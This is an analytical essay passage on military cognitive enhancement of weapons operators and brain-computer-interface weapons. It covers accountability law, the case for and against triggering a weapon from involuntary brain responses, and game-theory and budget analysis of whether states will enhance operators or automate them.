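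Being drugged or stimulated does not automatically take away an operator's control. People also make decisions when they are angry, bored or overconfident, and others still hold them responsible. A stimulated operator loses the relevant capacity when good reasons no longer make enough difference to the decision. How much is enough depends on the task. A small rise in mistaken approvals might be tolerable when the targets are incoming missiles over an empty sea, but not when they are vehicles in a town. Amoroso and Tamburrini's idea of varying human control according to the weapon and its use could extend to the operator, with stricter rules on drugs where a mistake is more likely to kill civilians.

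An operator who has taken a pill is easier to hold answerable than one augmented in most other ways. The operator knows they have taken it, a doctor has recorded the dose, and the military can test in advance how that person responds. It can also plan around the known effects. For example, it can have each strike reviewed by someone who has not taken the drug, since two people on the same stimulant might share the same overconfidence.

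An operator who is tired, has no rested replacement, has tried the drug before in realistic exercises and works with an undrugged reviewer could reasonably pass the test. A rested operator who takes the same drug in the hope of judging better has a weaker claim. The drug has little deficit to correct, so there is less benefit to offset the possible harm to judgement.

### An operator under electrical stimulation

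Electrical stimulation raises different problems from stimulant drugs. Its benefits are much less certain, and operators who perform well with it in rehearsal may not do so on duty.

If the current has no effect, the stimulated operator has as much control as they would without it. The danger is then that other people believe the device works. A commander who thinks the headset keeps people alert may extend the watch from eight hours to twelve or remove the second reviewer. The operator would then be more tired or less well supported, while official records showed them as enhanced.

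If the current changes an operator's judgement, the operator may struggle to notice. Many participants in trials can't reliably tell real stimulation from a sham, so an operator might not know whether the device is on or whether someone has altered its settings. Fischer and Ravizza require the decision process to be the person's own. Operators who understand the device, set it themselves and can switch it off have a much better claim to own their decision process than operators whose supervisor adjusts the current remotely.

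A force that wanted to use stimulation anyway would need to log the settings, let the operator turn the device off without penalty, and keep staffing and shift lengths the same as they would be without it. It should not count the device as evidence of an operator's capacity until trials show that stimulated people reject more faulty proposals. On present evidence, a stimulated operator may well have meaningful control, but probably not because of the stimulation.

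### If the commander ordered the drug

The British and German planners warned that something that increases endurance might impair clear and timely thought. Suppose a commander knows that a drug carries this risk and orders a crew to take it for a long shift. An operator then mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and civilians die.

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, the operator has probably not committed a war crime. The crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and this operator sincerely believed the target was military. The drug would matter more if the operator had known the passengers were civilians. Article 31 excuses people whose intoxication destroyed their capacity to understand or control their actions, unless they became intoxicated voluntarily and knew or disregarded the risk. An order to take the drug makes it much harder to call the intoxication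 voluntary. But a stimulant that makes someone rash is unlikely to destroy that capacity, so the excuse would usually fail. A court could still reduce the sentence.

The commander might also escape liability. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but if the operator made an honest mistake, there may have been no crime to prevent. To convict the commander directly, prosecutors would generally have to show intent, and a commander who wanted a wakeful crew did not intend to kill civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a similar gap with autonomous weapons, where everyone involved can cite something they could not foresee. With the drug, the commander did foresee the risk, but international criminal law may still not cover the conduct.

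Military law in many countries punishes negligence and dereliction of duty without requiring an intention to kill. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Knowingly impairing the person who does the verifying, when a safer choice was available, would be hard to reconcile with that duty. The state can also owe compensation for violations by its forces, even if nobody goes to prison. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that compensation has value but deny that it can replace punishing individuals.

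Blame for a drugged operator's mistake tends to fall on the operator, as it did after a bombing near Kandahar in April 2002. Harry Schmidt, an American F-16 pilot, saw gunfire and dropped a bomb after a controller had told him to hold fire. The gunfire came from a Canadian training exercise, and the bomb killed four soldiers. Schmidt and his flight leader, William Umbach, had taken dextroamphetamine. Their lawyers argued that the drug might have affected the pilots' judgement and that the Air Force had in effect pressed them to take it, since the consent form warned that a commander could ground someone who refused. The Air Force denied that the drug had contributed. It dropped the manslaughter charges, and in 2004 a general found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700.

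Nobody could prove what Schmidt would have done without the drug, and the same would be true in almost any similar case. Suppose rested operators make 10 serious errors in every thousand reviews, and a drug raises this to 15. About 10 of the 15 would have happened anyway, so the chance that the drug caused any particular error is about one in three. That is below even the civil standard of "more likely than not", although ordering operators to take the drug raised errors by half.

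The comparison changes if the crew is tired. Suppose tired operators make 40 errors per thousand reviews without the drug and 25 with it. A commander with no other crew reduces the danger by ordering the drug. But if a rested crew that would have made only 10 errors was asleep next door, the decision to use the tired crew accounts for 15 of the 25 errors, or 60 percent. The commander is then much more accountable for assigning the tired crew than for ordering the drug.

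Judging the order itself would make more sense than waiting for an error and trying to prove its cause. Investigators could ask what the commander knew about the drug, whether a rested crew was available and whether anyone could refuse. The operator would remain accountable for ignoring things that someone in their condition could still be expected to notice, such as an instruction to hold fire. A medical officer or manufacturer who hid a known side effect should also share responsibility. Shereshevsky's project on enhanced soldiers suggests that the law here is far from settled.

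### A duty to be enhanced

A tired operator might be wrong to refuse a pill that could prevent a mistaken strike. Santoni de Sio, Nadira Faulmüller and Nicole Vincent argued in 2014 that if safe, reliable and effective enhancers became available, people in civilian jobs such as surgery and aviation might sometimes acquire a duty to use them. Surgeons already have a duty to wash their hands, and taking a harmless pill that steadied their attention could seem like one more precaution.

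The argument depends heavily on the words "safe, reliable and effective". Present drugs do not meet that standard for a rested operator, though modafinil comes closer for an exhausted one with no replacement. The legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target then lends the argument some support. But taking a pill is more intrusive than washing one's hands, and it can harm the person who takes it. Imogen Goold and Hannah Maslen examined the surgeon's position in English negligence law and thought a court was unlikely to impose a duty to take the drug.

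A tired surgeon can usually postpone a routine operation, and a tired operator can often decline to approve a strike that isn't urgent. When operators can stop, they have a duty to do so and to say that they are tired. The argument for taking a pill to stay alert is strongest when stopping would lead to deaths, for example when the operator is the only person who can halt an automatic system's mistaken shot.

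A duty to enhance could also raise the standard expected of all operators. If people on a drug catch more errors, a court or commander might start to treat everyone who misses one as negligent, including those who refused the drug for good medical reasons. Some philosophers accept part of this because they think someone who can notice more should answer for more. That is reasonable for a person who has actually gained the ability, but it would be unfair to hold an unenhanced operator to the same standard, or to blame an enhanced one for lacking an improvement that the drug was supposed to produce but didn't.

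The larger risk is that a duty on operators to take stimulants would relieve their employer of its own duties. Armed forces decide how many people to train, how long shifts last and how many targets each person reviews. If operators had to take stimulants whenever they were tired, a force could stay permanently understaffed and blame individual operators for the resulting mistakes. The force's first duty is to provide enough rested people, and any duty on operators to take a drug could arise only in emergencies that the force had made reasonable efforts to avoid. Even then, the duty would make it hard to claim that the operator had freely consented.

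## Whether an attack ordered through a brain–computer interface is a human decision

An operator on a drug or under electrical stimulation still has to press a button or say yes before a weapon fires. A brain–computer interface could remove that step, and some designs would fire the weapon before the operator knew there was anything to decide. In *Merging man and machine* (*International Review of the Red Cross*), Koecke (2025) tests two hypothetical designs against the law of war, while accepting that they may never exist. In both, an operator with a brain implant controls a distant ground vehicle armed with a machine gun.

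### Firing by command and firing by reaction

In Mode A, the operator fires by deliberate command. They move a 360-degree camera on the vehicle, look for targets and decide whether to attack. To fire, they imagine pressing a button with their right hand, and software passes the order to the gun. This saves only the time it takes to move a hand.

Mode B uses the same involuntary brain response that researchers have used to sort pictures. The operator sees pictures of the vehicle's surroundings, one every 200 to 500 milliseconds, and the software treats a response as an order to fire. The response comes about 250 to 500 milliseconds after a target appears, when the operator may not yet be aware of the target, let alone have decided to shoot. The operator can disconnect the interface at any time, but can't choose whether a particular picture makes the gun fire.

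The military case for Mode B assumes that a brain spots targets faster than a computer. Two earlier legal studies, *Brave New World* (White, 2008) and *Weaponising Neurotechnology* (Noll, 2014), make the same assumption, and both cite a 1989 book for the brain's speed. Recognition software can now process a picture in far less than 250 milliseconds, so an army willing to fire without a conscious human decision could use the software instead. People may still recognise some things that software misses, but White notes that the brain takes longer over ambiguous objects, so it would slow down in the cases where it was most useful.

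### What a weapons review would ask

The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Koecke argues that this duty covers an interface that includes a person. An enemy could not fire a captured gun vehicle as they could a captured rifle, because the vehicle works only with its operator's brain. She concludes that the operator becomes part of the weapon system while remaining a combatant, with a combatant's rights and duties, so the review must examine the brain and the gun together.

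The reviewers would ask whether the operator can tell fighters from civilians and weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Koecke finds that a Mode A operator, who can hesitate and look again, can make both judgments as well as anyone who controls a weapon remotely, so Mode A is lawful.

Mode B does worse on both. In a 2017 US Army experiment that Koecke cites, participants viewed pictures in rapid succession and had to respond to people carrying guns but not to unarmed people. Median error rates ranged from 5 to 12 percent, depending on the set-up. Even when an operator correctly spots a gun, the person carrying it may not be a fighter. For example, a man firing a rifle near a platoon may have shot a wolf that took one of his goats.

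Supporters of Mode B could reply that testing would show whether an operator's reactions are reliable. The operator would fight simulated battles, then review each scene slowly and say whether they would have chosen to fire. If their reactions nearly always matched their considered judgements, the army could predict that their attacks would be lawful without supervising each one. Koecke calls this an out-of-the-loop standard and rejects it. The Protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians, which applies during an operation as well as before it. A Mode B operator can at best do as well as the same person deciding consciously, so an army can't argue, as it might for an autonomous weapon, that Mode B makes fewer mistakes than people. Letting the operator decide consciously is therefore an obvious precaution.

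Military necessity might excuse an army from this precaution if taking it would make the army too slow. Koecke replies that a ban would bind both sides, so neither would fall behind, and that an army cannot use the pace of battle as an excuse when its own weapons created that pace. Neither reply helps much against an enemy who ignores the ban or uses fully autonomous weapons. Improvements in recognition software support her conclusion better, because an army can now get most of Mode B's speed without using a brain at all.

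Koecke therefore applies an on-the-loop standard to Mode B, under which operators must be able to supervise their own unconscious reactions. Mode A already meets a stricter standard, since the operator orders every shot. To decide whether a Mode B operator can predictably ensure lawful targeting, she uses a model by the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, which has three elements:

- **Awareness.** The operator must understand the mission, how the interface works and when their own reactions are unreliable. Testing and briefings can provide this.
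- **Weaponeering.** The operator must be able to judge whether the weapon suits the situation and decline to use it. A Mode B operator can, because they can switch it off.
- **Context control.** The operator must be able to adjust the system during an operation, for example by capping how many targets it may shoot in a given time, and to call off an attack.

A Mode B operator can set the cap but can't call off a shot, because the signal that triggers the gun comes before awareness. Koecke concludes that nobody can predict with reasonable certainty that the operator's attacks will be lawful, and that Mode B is therefore unlawful from the outset, wherever an army uses it.

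That last step is debatable. Koecke acknowledges that lawyers could judge precautions attack by attack, which would let states develop Mode B weapons but restrict their use. In a desert containing only enemy tanks, Mode B might endanger fewer civilians than a conscious operator would in a crowded city. A negative review might also change little in practice. According to Noll, only nine of the Protocol's 158 parties had formal review procedures, and states rarely publish the results.

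### Whether legal judgement needs words

Noll, a law professor at Lund University, doubts that anyone can apply the law of war without conscious thought. When sensors on a jet detect the ultraviolet light of a missile's exhaust, the aircraft can release decoys at once, because it only needs to detect the missile. A soldier who detects a person must also work out whether that person is an ally, a civilian or an enemy. Weighing civilian harm is harder still, because the soldier has to imagine deaths that have not happened and compare them with a military gain that can't be measured in the same unit.

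Noll thinks this kind of judgement depends on language, as when a commander discusses a strike with a legal adviser. To show what would be lost without language, he imagines recording the brain activity and eye movements of leading legal experts as they judge simulated attacks. Engineers would turn the patterns into software for a weapon. The software might reproduce the experts' verdicts, but it would leave out how they put reasons into words and argue with colleagues.

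Koecke replies that the rule on civilian harm leaves a fairly broad margin of judgement, and that soldiers in the heat of combat do not debate with themselves either. This is a good reply if Noll means that every shot needs separate deliberation. Soldiers and lawyers put much of the reasoning into words beforehand, when they write and learn the rules of engagement, and afterwards, when they explain what happened. But someone must still be able to act on an objection before the weapon fires, and Koecke keeps that part of Noll's argument by demanding a veto.

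Noll accepts that a human review of each targeting decision could solve the legal problem, but it would use up the time the weapon was supposed to save. The reviewer would also be under pressure to agree, because the system would seem to have the authority of neuroscience and every doubt would slow the system down.

### A vehicle that nobody saw

Suppose a Mode B operator is watching pictures of a road when a van appears. The operator's brain responds 0.3 seconds later, and the gun fires 0.2 seconds after that. When asked afterwards, the operator says they saw no vehicle.

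The operator may be telling the truth. White describes people with damage to the visual part of the brain who can say where an object is without being aware of seeing it, so a brain can register something the person doesn't notice. But the operator's brain may also have reacted to a shadow or a sudden movement, or the software may have mistaken random activity for a response, and the recording can't show which of these happened.

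Even a fairly accurate system would often be wrong, because most pictures contain no target. Suppose the operator sees 1,000 pictures at four a second, and ten of them show a lawful target. If the gun fires at nine of those ten and at 5 percent of the other 990, it fires about 59 times, and about 50 of those shots are mistakes.

Nobody decided to attack the van. An engineer or commander had decided how strong a brain response must be before the gun fires, which sets the balance between missed targets and mistaken shots. The commander chose the road, and the operator agreed to connect. Together they authorised the gun to fire at whatever provoked a strong enough response, much as the crew that launches a Harpy authorises it to attack whatever radar it finds. The operator's brain served as a sensor, so Mode B is closer to an autonomous weapon than to a rifle, even though every shot involves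 a human brain. Noll also cites an experiment in which pooled brain signals from several people detected targets better than one person's signals. A gun connected to such a group might fire even if no single member had reacted strongly enough to trigger it.

A court would struggle to convict the operator. The war crime of wilful killing requires an act and a guilty state of mind, and White argues that prosecutors may be unable to prove either when a weapon fires on recognition. They could instead rely on the operator's earlier decision to connect. An operator who knew how often the gun fired by mistake would be like a driver who knows they have seizures and drives anyway. Prosecutors could prove recklessness more easily than intent in such a case. According to White, earlier international tribunals accepted recklessness for some war crimes, but the International Criminal Court's statute generally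 requires intent and knowledge.

White would therefore extend command responsibility to the officers who approve such weapons and the engineers who design them. Noll objects that command responsibility requires a subordinate who can commit a crime, and by White's own account the operator may not be able to. But lawmakers could avoid this problem by making it a separate crime to approve a weapon that creates an unreasonable risk to civilians.

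A veto would have helped only if the operator had known that a shot was coming. The table assumes a system that gives a warning as soon as the brain responds and then waits. It uses the reaction times that Woods and colleagues measured and an assumed 20 seconds for the judgement.

| Time after the van appears | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | The brain responds and the operator gets a warning |
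| 0.5 seconds | The gun fires, unless the system waits |
| About 0.53 seconds | An operator who cancels every shot could press the button |
| About 0.85 seconds | An operator could make a very simple choice, such as between coloured letters |
| 20.3 seconds | An operator could finish judging whether the van is a lawful target |

Without an interface, an operator who needed 20 seconds to judge the van and 0.2 seconds to press a button would fire at 20.2 seconds. Mode B with a useful veto would take a tenth of a second longer, which supports Noll's point about lost time. The interface could still draw the operator's attention to the van, but the operator should then give the order.

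The brain may have a faster veto of its own. The physiologist Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked and to note on a fast clock when they first intended to move. According to White, brain activity began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and people became aware of their decision about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet thought they still had about 100 milliseconds to stop the movement.

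Scientists and philosophers dispute what these timings mean. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects that Libet assumed people can't begin to consider a veto until they are conscious of what they might veto. In any case, Mode B does not wait for an intention to move, so the operator could not stop the gun by holding back their hand. White also warns of weapons triggered by the brain activity that precedes a movement. On Libet's figures, such a weapon could fire about a third of a second before the operator was aware of any decision.

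Afina (2019), in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, calls for a fail-safe and an unconditional power to override the machine. In Mode B, the operator would have that power over each shot only if the system waited. Using involuntary signals to stop a weapon would be safer. Gielas describes a brain response that occurs when someone sees a machine make a mistake, which experimenters have used to correct robots. If an interface misread this signal, it would usually cause a delay rather than a death. However, the operator has to see the mistake first, so the signal might divert a missile in flight but could not stop a bullet already fired.

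### Misread, forged and suggested commands

Conscious command alone does not make Mode A safe, because software has to interpret the operator's brain activity. An operator who thinks "if he raises that rifle, I'll press" might produce activity close to the firing pattern. Gielas points out that after a wrongful killing it may be hard to tell whether the operator intended it, the device failed or the software misread a signal.

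Suppose the software checks for an order four times a second and, once in every 10,000 checks, mistakes a stray thought for an order. It makes 14,400 checks an hour, so the gun would fire by mistake about 1.4 times an hour on average. If the operator had to hold down a physical switch to arm the gun, and did so for one minute in the hour, the average would fall to 0.024. Koecke approves Mode A on the assumption that the software reads orders correctly. A proper review would have to test the software on operators who are tired, frightened and distracted.

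Engineers could also turn Mode A into something like Mode B without changing the implant. If they programmed the software to fire at the first sign of an imagined button press, the gun might go off while the operator was still deciding. The software could start aiming at that first sign, provided it waited for the complete command before firing.

An enemy might forge the command. Lubell and Al-Khateeb describe how an attacker could intercept the data and insert malicious code, perhaps disabling hundreds of interfaces at once. Afina warns that an intruder might damage a user's memory or personality. If the enemy sent a false order directly to the gun, the operator would be innocent, and separate records from the implant and the gun might prove it. A false warning sent to the operator's brain would be more insidious, because the operator would give a genuine order in response to a threat that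 did not exist. Hackers can put false warnings on a screen too, but an operator is more likely to check a screen than something that feels like their own perception.

A two-way interface can plant a mistaken belief even if nobody hacks it. Lubell and Al-Khateeb imagine an AI system that notices a threat the soldier has seen but not registered, and alerts the brain directly, which they compare to a comrade shouting "enemy to your left". The soldier then turns and fires. Such a system would help form the intention to fire, whereas lawyers usually think of weapons as tools that carry out human intentions.

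Koecke's distinction between the two modes does not address this problem. An operator could deliberately imagine pressing the button, as Mode A requires, because an AI system had made a harmless van seem threatening. Lubell and Al-Khateeb think it unrealistic to expect users to question such alerts, since the alerts are meant to speed up their reactions. They suggest that weapons reviews should cover the accuracy of the alerts and how the interface affects the user's actions, and that training should help users recognise input from the machine, though they say more research is needed on whether users can do so. The system could record what it sent and when, whether or not users can recognise it.

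Human commanders could also use the interface to influence a soldier, for example by stimulating the brain or triggering the release of hormones. Lubell and Al-Khateeb argue that a commander who did so might be as responsible for the result as if they had given a direct order, and that the soldier might be less guilty.

Brain recordings might help investigators assign blame. Gielas suggests that records of stress and mental load could help separate honest mistakes from deliberate misconduct, though she warns that they would seriously intrude on soldiers' privacy. But a record of stress does not show what someone intended. White adds that an accused operator could probably refuse to hand over brain data, because the International Criminal Court's statute protects people from self-incrimination. A record of what the machine sent to the brain would avoid that problem and often reveal more.

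Gielas notes that a total ban on military interfaces could hold back medical research, and describes narrower options. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people without banning other military lasers. They could likewise allow interfaces that monitor fatigue but forbid any that control weapons directly. Such a rule would exclude both of Koecke's modes, and armies that accepted it would lose little speed.

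### The comparison with trained reflexes

Defenders of Mode B can point out that soldiers already kill before they have time to think. When a man swings a rifle towards a soldier who has trained for years, the soldier may shoot him before being able to say why. Courts still treat the shot as the soldier's own act. If Libet was right, the brain initiates even an unhurried movement of the wrist before the person is aware of deciding to make it. A shot can therefore be a human decision without conscious deliberation.

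But a soldier can still hold back before a reflex shot. Soldiers practise both firing and not firing on ranges that mix armed and civilian figures, and they can sometimes stop a hand that has begun to move. Mode B takes its signal from an earlier stage, when the brain has noticed something but the person has not begun to act. Soldiers notice many things they would never shoot. A child running into the road might well provoke a strong brain response in any operator, and the gun could treat that response as an order to fire.

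The circumstances also differ, because a soldier who fires by reflex usually faces an immediate threat to their life, while the operator of a distant vehicle mostly risks losing a machine and can often wait. The soldier can generally say afterwards what they saw, so an instructor can correct the mistake or a court can judge it. An operator who saw nothing cannot give that account, and may not know what to do differently next time.

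Engineers could have the implant read only the final command to the trigger finger, after the last moment at which the operator could have stopped. The operator could then still hold back, as a trained soldier can. But the nerves and muscles of the hand need less than a tenth of a second to carry out that command, so the weapon would fire only slightly sooner than an ordinary gun.

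## Whether rivalry leads states to enhance people or replace them

A government may want an interface that saves only a fraction of a second if it thinks its rivals have one. But a state that wants to be faster can also give the operator's task to a machine.

### The national interest argument

According to the UK Ministry of Defence study, countries that decline to develop augmentation may lose influence, prosperity and security to those that do. Public opinion will affect how willing a country is to develop it, especially in a democracy, but the planners expect governments to decide based on national interest, whatever ethicists or the public think. They criticise liberal democracies for a "wait and see" approach that lets adversaries get ahead.

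*MOD’s Universal Soldier* (2021), a blog post from Britain's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, compares augmentation to cyber warfare, where those who can use the technology have an advantage over those who can't or won't. It quotes a warning from Florence Parly, then the French defence minister, that "not everyone shares our scruples".

In *MoD report urges embrace of human augmentation to fully exploit drones*, the campaign group Drone Wars objects that people have used this argument for centuries to develop and sell weapons. That does not show the argument is wrong, but the same reasoning would support any technology a rival might adopt, so the argument needs evidence that augmentation gives an advantage. The planners' own examples of competitive investment are gene editing and AI, and AI could replace operators as well as assist them. The planners also accept that a state may be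 able to protect itself against augmented enemies without augmenting anyone.

### Two choices, then three

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to enhance their operators. Enhancement gives a military advantage worth 6 over an unenhanced rival, but its drawbacks, including the harm to the people enhanced, take away 2. If only one state enhances, it gains 4 and the other loses 6. If both do, the advantages cancel out and each is 2 worse off than if neither had.

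Each state does better by enhancing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 0 if its rival abstains, and loses 2 instead of 6 if its rival enhances. Both therefore enhance, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the Belfer Center's *Augmentation Nation*, Davis and colleagues warn of a similar "security dilemma", in which each side feels it must outdo the other.

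The pressure to enhance depends on how well enhancement works. If the advantage were worth only 1 and enhancing still subtracted 2, a state would lose by enhancing whatever its rival did. Current drugs and electrical stimulation look closer to this case for rested operators. But governments act on what they believe, and Davis and colleagues note that it is hard to monitor what a state does to its soldiers in laboratories. Reports of Chinese and Russian programmes could therefore start a race even if the programmes achieve little.

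Some effects of enhancement would not cancel out if both sides enhanced their crews. More alert crews might shoot down fewer airliners, which would benefit both sides, but faster crews might harm both by leaving their governments less time to think in a crisis.

Suppose each state can also automate the task, which gives an advantage of 10 and costs 3. The table shows the first state's result, which is its own advantage minus both its rival's advantage and its own cost.

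| First state's choice | Rival does nothing | Rival enhances | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −6 | −10 |
| Enhance | 4 | −2 | −6 |
| Automate | 7 | 1 | −3 |

Automation is the best choice in every column, so both states automate and each ends up 3 worse off. They would have lost less if both had stopped at enhancement, but neither could trust the other to do so. The figures are invented, but they show why the national interest argument is incomplete, since it compares enhancement only with doing nothing and a state under pressure would also consider automation.

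### When automation is the better choice

Software is easy to copy and quick to improve. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop (2026) that innovation in drones now happens "in terms of weeks", so the department avoids buying one design and keeping it for good. If a drone's software improved every four weeks, an implant that took ten years to develop would compete with the 130th version. The British and German planners warn that obsolescence could be an even bigger problem for augmentation than for computers. Implants would be especially hard to update, and augmented people would need power supplies, software maintenance and specialist medical support.

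Davis and colleagues suggest that a rival might respond to enhanced operators by building devices to jam neural interfaces, or by relying more on autonomous systems, instead of enhancing its own operators. A state could then spend years enhancing its operators and find that its opponent had replaced its own with autonomous systems.

Automation loses its advantage where law or policy forbids a machine to act alone, or where someone has to weigh the harm to civilians and answer for the decision. Jamming can favour either enhancing people or replacing them. A pilot or tank gunner on the spot can still act when a drone loses its link to a distant operator or data centre. But the risk of jamming is also a reason to let the drone finish its attack alone, and a pilot who directs drones through a brain interface needs a working link too.

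A state can also automate most of a task and enhance the person who does the rest. Suppose staff take ten minutes to find a target and an officer takes 20 seconds to approve the strike. Cutting the approval time by 30 percent saves only 1 percent of the total time. If software finds the target in one second, the same cut saves 29 percent. AI therefore increases the pressure to enhance operators, but only while a person still has to approve the strike.

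### How rules on human approval add to the pressure

Speeding up human approval saves more time when the rules require it for more attacks. Suppose the machine's part of each attack takes *m* seconds, a human approval takes *J* seconds, and the rules require approval for a share *p* of attacks. The average attack then takes *m* + *p* × *J* seconds. An enhancement that cuts approval time by 30 percent saves an average of 0.3 × *p* × *J* seconds per attack. If *J* is 20, it saves nothing when no attack needs approval, three seconds when half do, and six when all do.

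In the game, a rule that made machines wait for approval might cut the advantage of automation from 10 to 4. Automation would then be worth 1 after its cost, while enhancement would still be worth 4, so both states would enhance. If only one state followed the rule and its rival automated fully, enhancement would be the law-abiding state's least bad choice. It would lose 6 by enhancing, compared with 9 by automating within the rule and 10 by doing nothing.

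Anyone who wants strict human control but opposes altering operators' brains faces a conflict, since securing strict control could make it harder to prevent the alterations. Much depends on what the rule requires. If a signature is enough, commanders can shorten the review, as officers reported happening in Gaza, and have little reason to enhance anyone. The pressure to enhance operators is greatest when a rule requires a real review but doesn't limit the pace of attacks.

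A minimum review time would remove much of the pressure to make operators faster. If every review had to last at least 60 seconds, an operator who could finish in 14 would have no advantage over one who needed 20. A cap on the number of attacks would have a similar effect. Operators would still get tired under either rule, so some demand for stimulants would remain.

A state could also restrict enhancement directly. Davis and colleagues cite a 2020 opinion by the French defence ministry's ethics committee, which would prohibit any cognitive augmentation that affected a soldier's free will in deciding to fire. A force that followed both this principle and a strict approval rule would have to accept a slower pace, improve its sensors and software, or make more decisions before launch.

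### What states are paying for

For fiscal year 2027, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) requested far more money for machines than for enhancing people. The table compares four lines from its list of research and development programmes, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

| Programme | 2026 | 2027 request | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $226 million | $54.6 billion | Drones and other uncrewed systems |
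| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | $827 million | $1.37 billion | Drones that fly with crewed Air Force jets |
| DARPA Warfighting Performance | $395 million | $364 million | Biological materials, military medicine and some work on human performance |
| Air Force Human Effectiveness Applied Research | $145 million | $103 million | Human performance, training, safety and work with new technology |

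The first line exaggerates the contrast. The autonomous warfare group took over Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the request covers all uncrewed systems, including procurement, training and maintenance. That sum is mandatory funding, which Congress would have to approve outside its normal annual spending bills. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes the group's increase as apparently the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office.

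The previous year's request provides a more cautious comparison. It included $13.4 billion for autonomy, $9.4 billion of it for aircraft (Breaking Defense, 2025). The two human-performance lines totaled about $412 million, a ratio of roughly 33 to 1. But the autonomy figure includes remotely operated systems as well as autonomous ones, according to Sherman's *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (2025), and it covers purchases as well as research.

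Comparing items within the Air Force's research budget avoids some of these problems. For 2027, the Air Force requested about 13 times as much for drones to accompany its pilots as for applied research on human effectiveness. Enemark's hypothetical pilot would supervise drones of this kind through a brain interface.

Even the human-performance budget lines fund little cognitive enhancement. HigherGov's *Warfighting Performance* shows DARPA money going to corrosion protection, blood substitutes and smart bandages, with smaller efforts on alertness, sleep and the brain's ability to adapt. The Air Force line also covers training and safety, according to HigherGov's *Human Effectiveness Applied Research*. Still, Defence Blog's *Pentagon seeks AI-driven bio solutions to protect troops* describes a DARPA call for proposals on cognitive resilience, neural processing and fatigue.

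Budgets are imperfect evidence of what a government values. Aircraft cost far more than drug trials, and a force could give modafinil to all its pilots without a large research programme. Another $58.7 billion of the 2027 research request is classified and might include work on enhancement or autonomy. Still, the request would cut both human-performance lines and greatly increase funding for uncrewed systems. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is already driving the United States into a race to enhance its operators.

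European governments have also committed large sums to machines. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems. In October 2025 Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, announced €10 billion for drones over the coming years, and France's military spending law for 2024–2030 set aside €5 billion for them. For human enhancement, Davis and colleagues list British prototype competitions, a French exoskeleton and German military research, but give no national totals. NATO has pursued both, adopting a strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement in 2024 and buying a version of the Maven targeting system in 2025.

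### The case for a national programme

Davis and colleagues think these budgets show a dangerous neglect of enhancement. They point out that biotechnology received less than 4 percent of DARPA's budget in 2024, and that American work is scattered among agencies with no common strategy. They warn that "delay is decline" and want the United States to treat augmentation as a defence domain on a par with cyber or space.

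Five of their eight recommendations would build up American capability. They call for continued DARPA research with a board to review threats and misuse, more money for technologies such as neural interfaces and gene therapies, a White House initiative to coordinate agencies, partnerships with private companies, and a programme to train specialists. The other three would set limits. The United States would agree ethical red lines with its allies, make augmentations reversible and subject to informed consent, and lead negotiations on global norms. The red lines would rule out non-consensual experiments, inheritable genetic changes and irreversible augmentations.

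Coordination and consent are sensible aims even for a small programme. The case for a large one is weaker, because the brief does not compare augmentation with spending the same money on automation. Its list of cognitive augmentations includes AI decision-support systems, which blurs the choice between improving a person and giving part of the task to a machine. Many of its examples, such as exoskeletons and gene editing for endurance, have little to do with an operator judging a target.

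The two halves of the programme may also conflict, because a rival could take a surge in American research as proof that it must respond, whatever Washington says about restraint. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that formal arms control is unlikely because states distrust each other and compliance is hard to verify. They expect norms such as informed consent to spread first among allies.

### Allies that enhance at different rates

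Even close allies may disagree about what they can do to their personnel. The British and German planners expect allies to adopt augmentation unevenly because of differences in law, culture and money, which would make it harder for their forces to work together. Davis and colleagues give the example of American troops who can fight around the clock alongside an allied unit that still needs to sleep. They also imagine augmented Americans sharing information too fast for their partners to follow.

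If two allies must both approve a strike, the slower one limits how much time enhancement saves. Suppose an unenhanced officer needs 20 seconds to review a target and an enhanced one needs 14. If they review it at the same time, enhancing only one saves no time, because the decision still takes 20 seconds. If one reviews it after the other, enhancing one cuts the total from 40 seconds to 34, a saving of 15 percent, while enhancing both would save 30 percent. The enhanced ally would have a reason to press its partner to enhance too, or to leave it out of the decision.

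Davis and colleagues suggest giving simplified data feeds to allies who lack the new equipment, and being open about which enhancements American forces use. The planners propose common rules for sharing sensitive biological data, perhaps modelled on the rules for sharing intelligence. These measures would help with equipment and information but would not settle a disagreement of principle. A French commander who accepted the ethics committee's view might refuse to rely on an American operator whose device altered the decision to fire.

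### Pressure on the individual operator

The same competition can take place inside a unit. Suppose ten equally good officers compete for one promotion, each with a one in ten chance. If one officer takes a drug that improves performance, that officer's chances rise. If all ten take it, each is back to one in ten and all of them bear the side effects. If nine take it, the officer who refuses has worse odds than before, even if no one has ordered the officers to take it.

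Commanders can increase the pressure by setting workloads to suit enhanced staff. An operator who needs ten minutes per target can review 48 targets in an eight-hour shift, while an enhanced colleague who needs seven minutes can review 68. If the commander sets a quota of 60, the unenhanced operator has eight minutes for each target and must skip part of the check, fall behind or take the drug.

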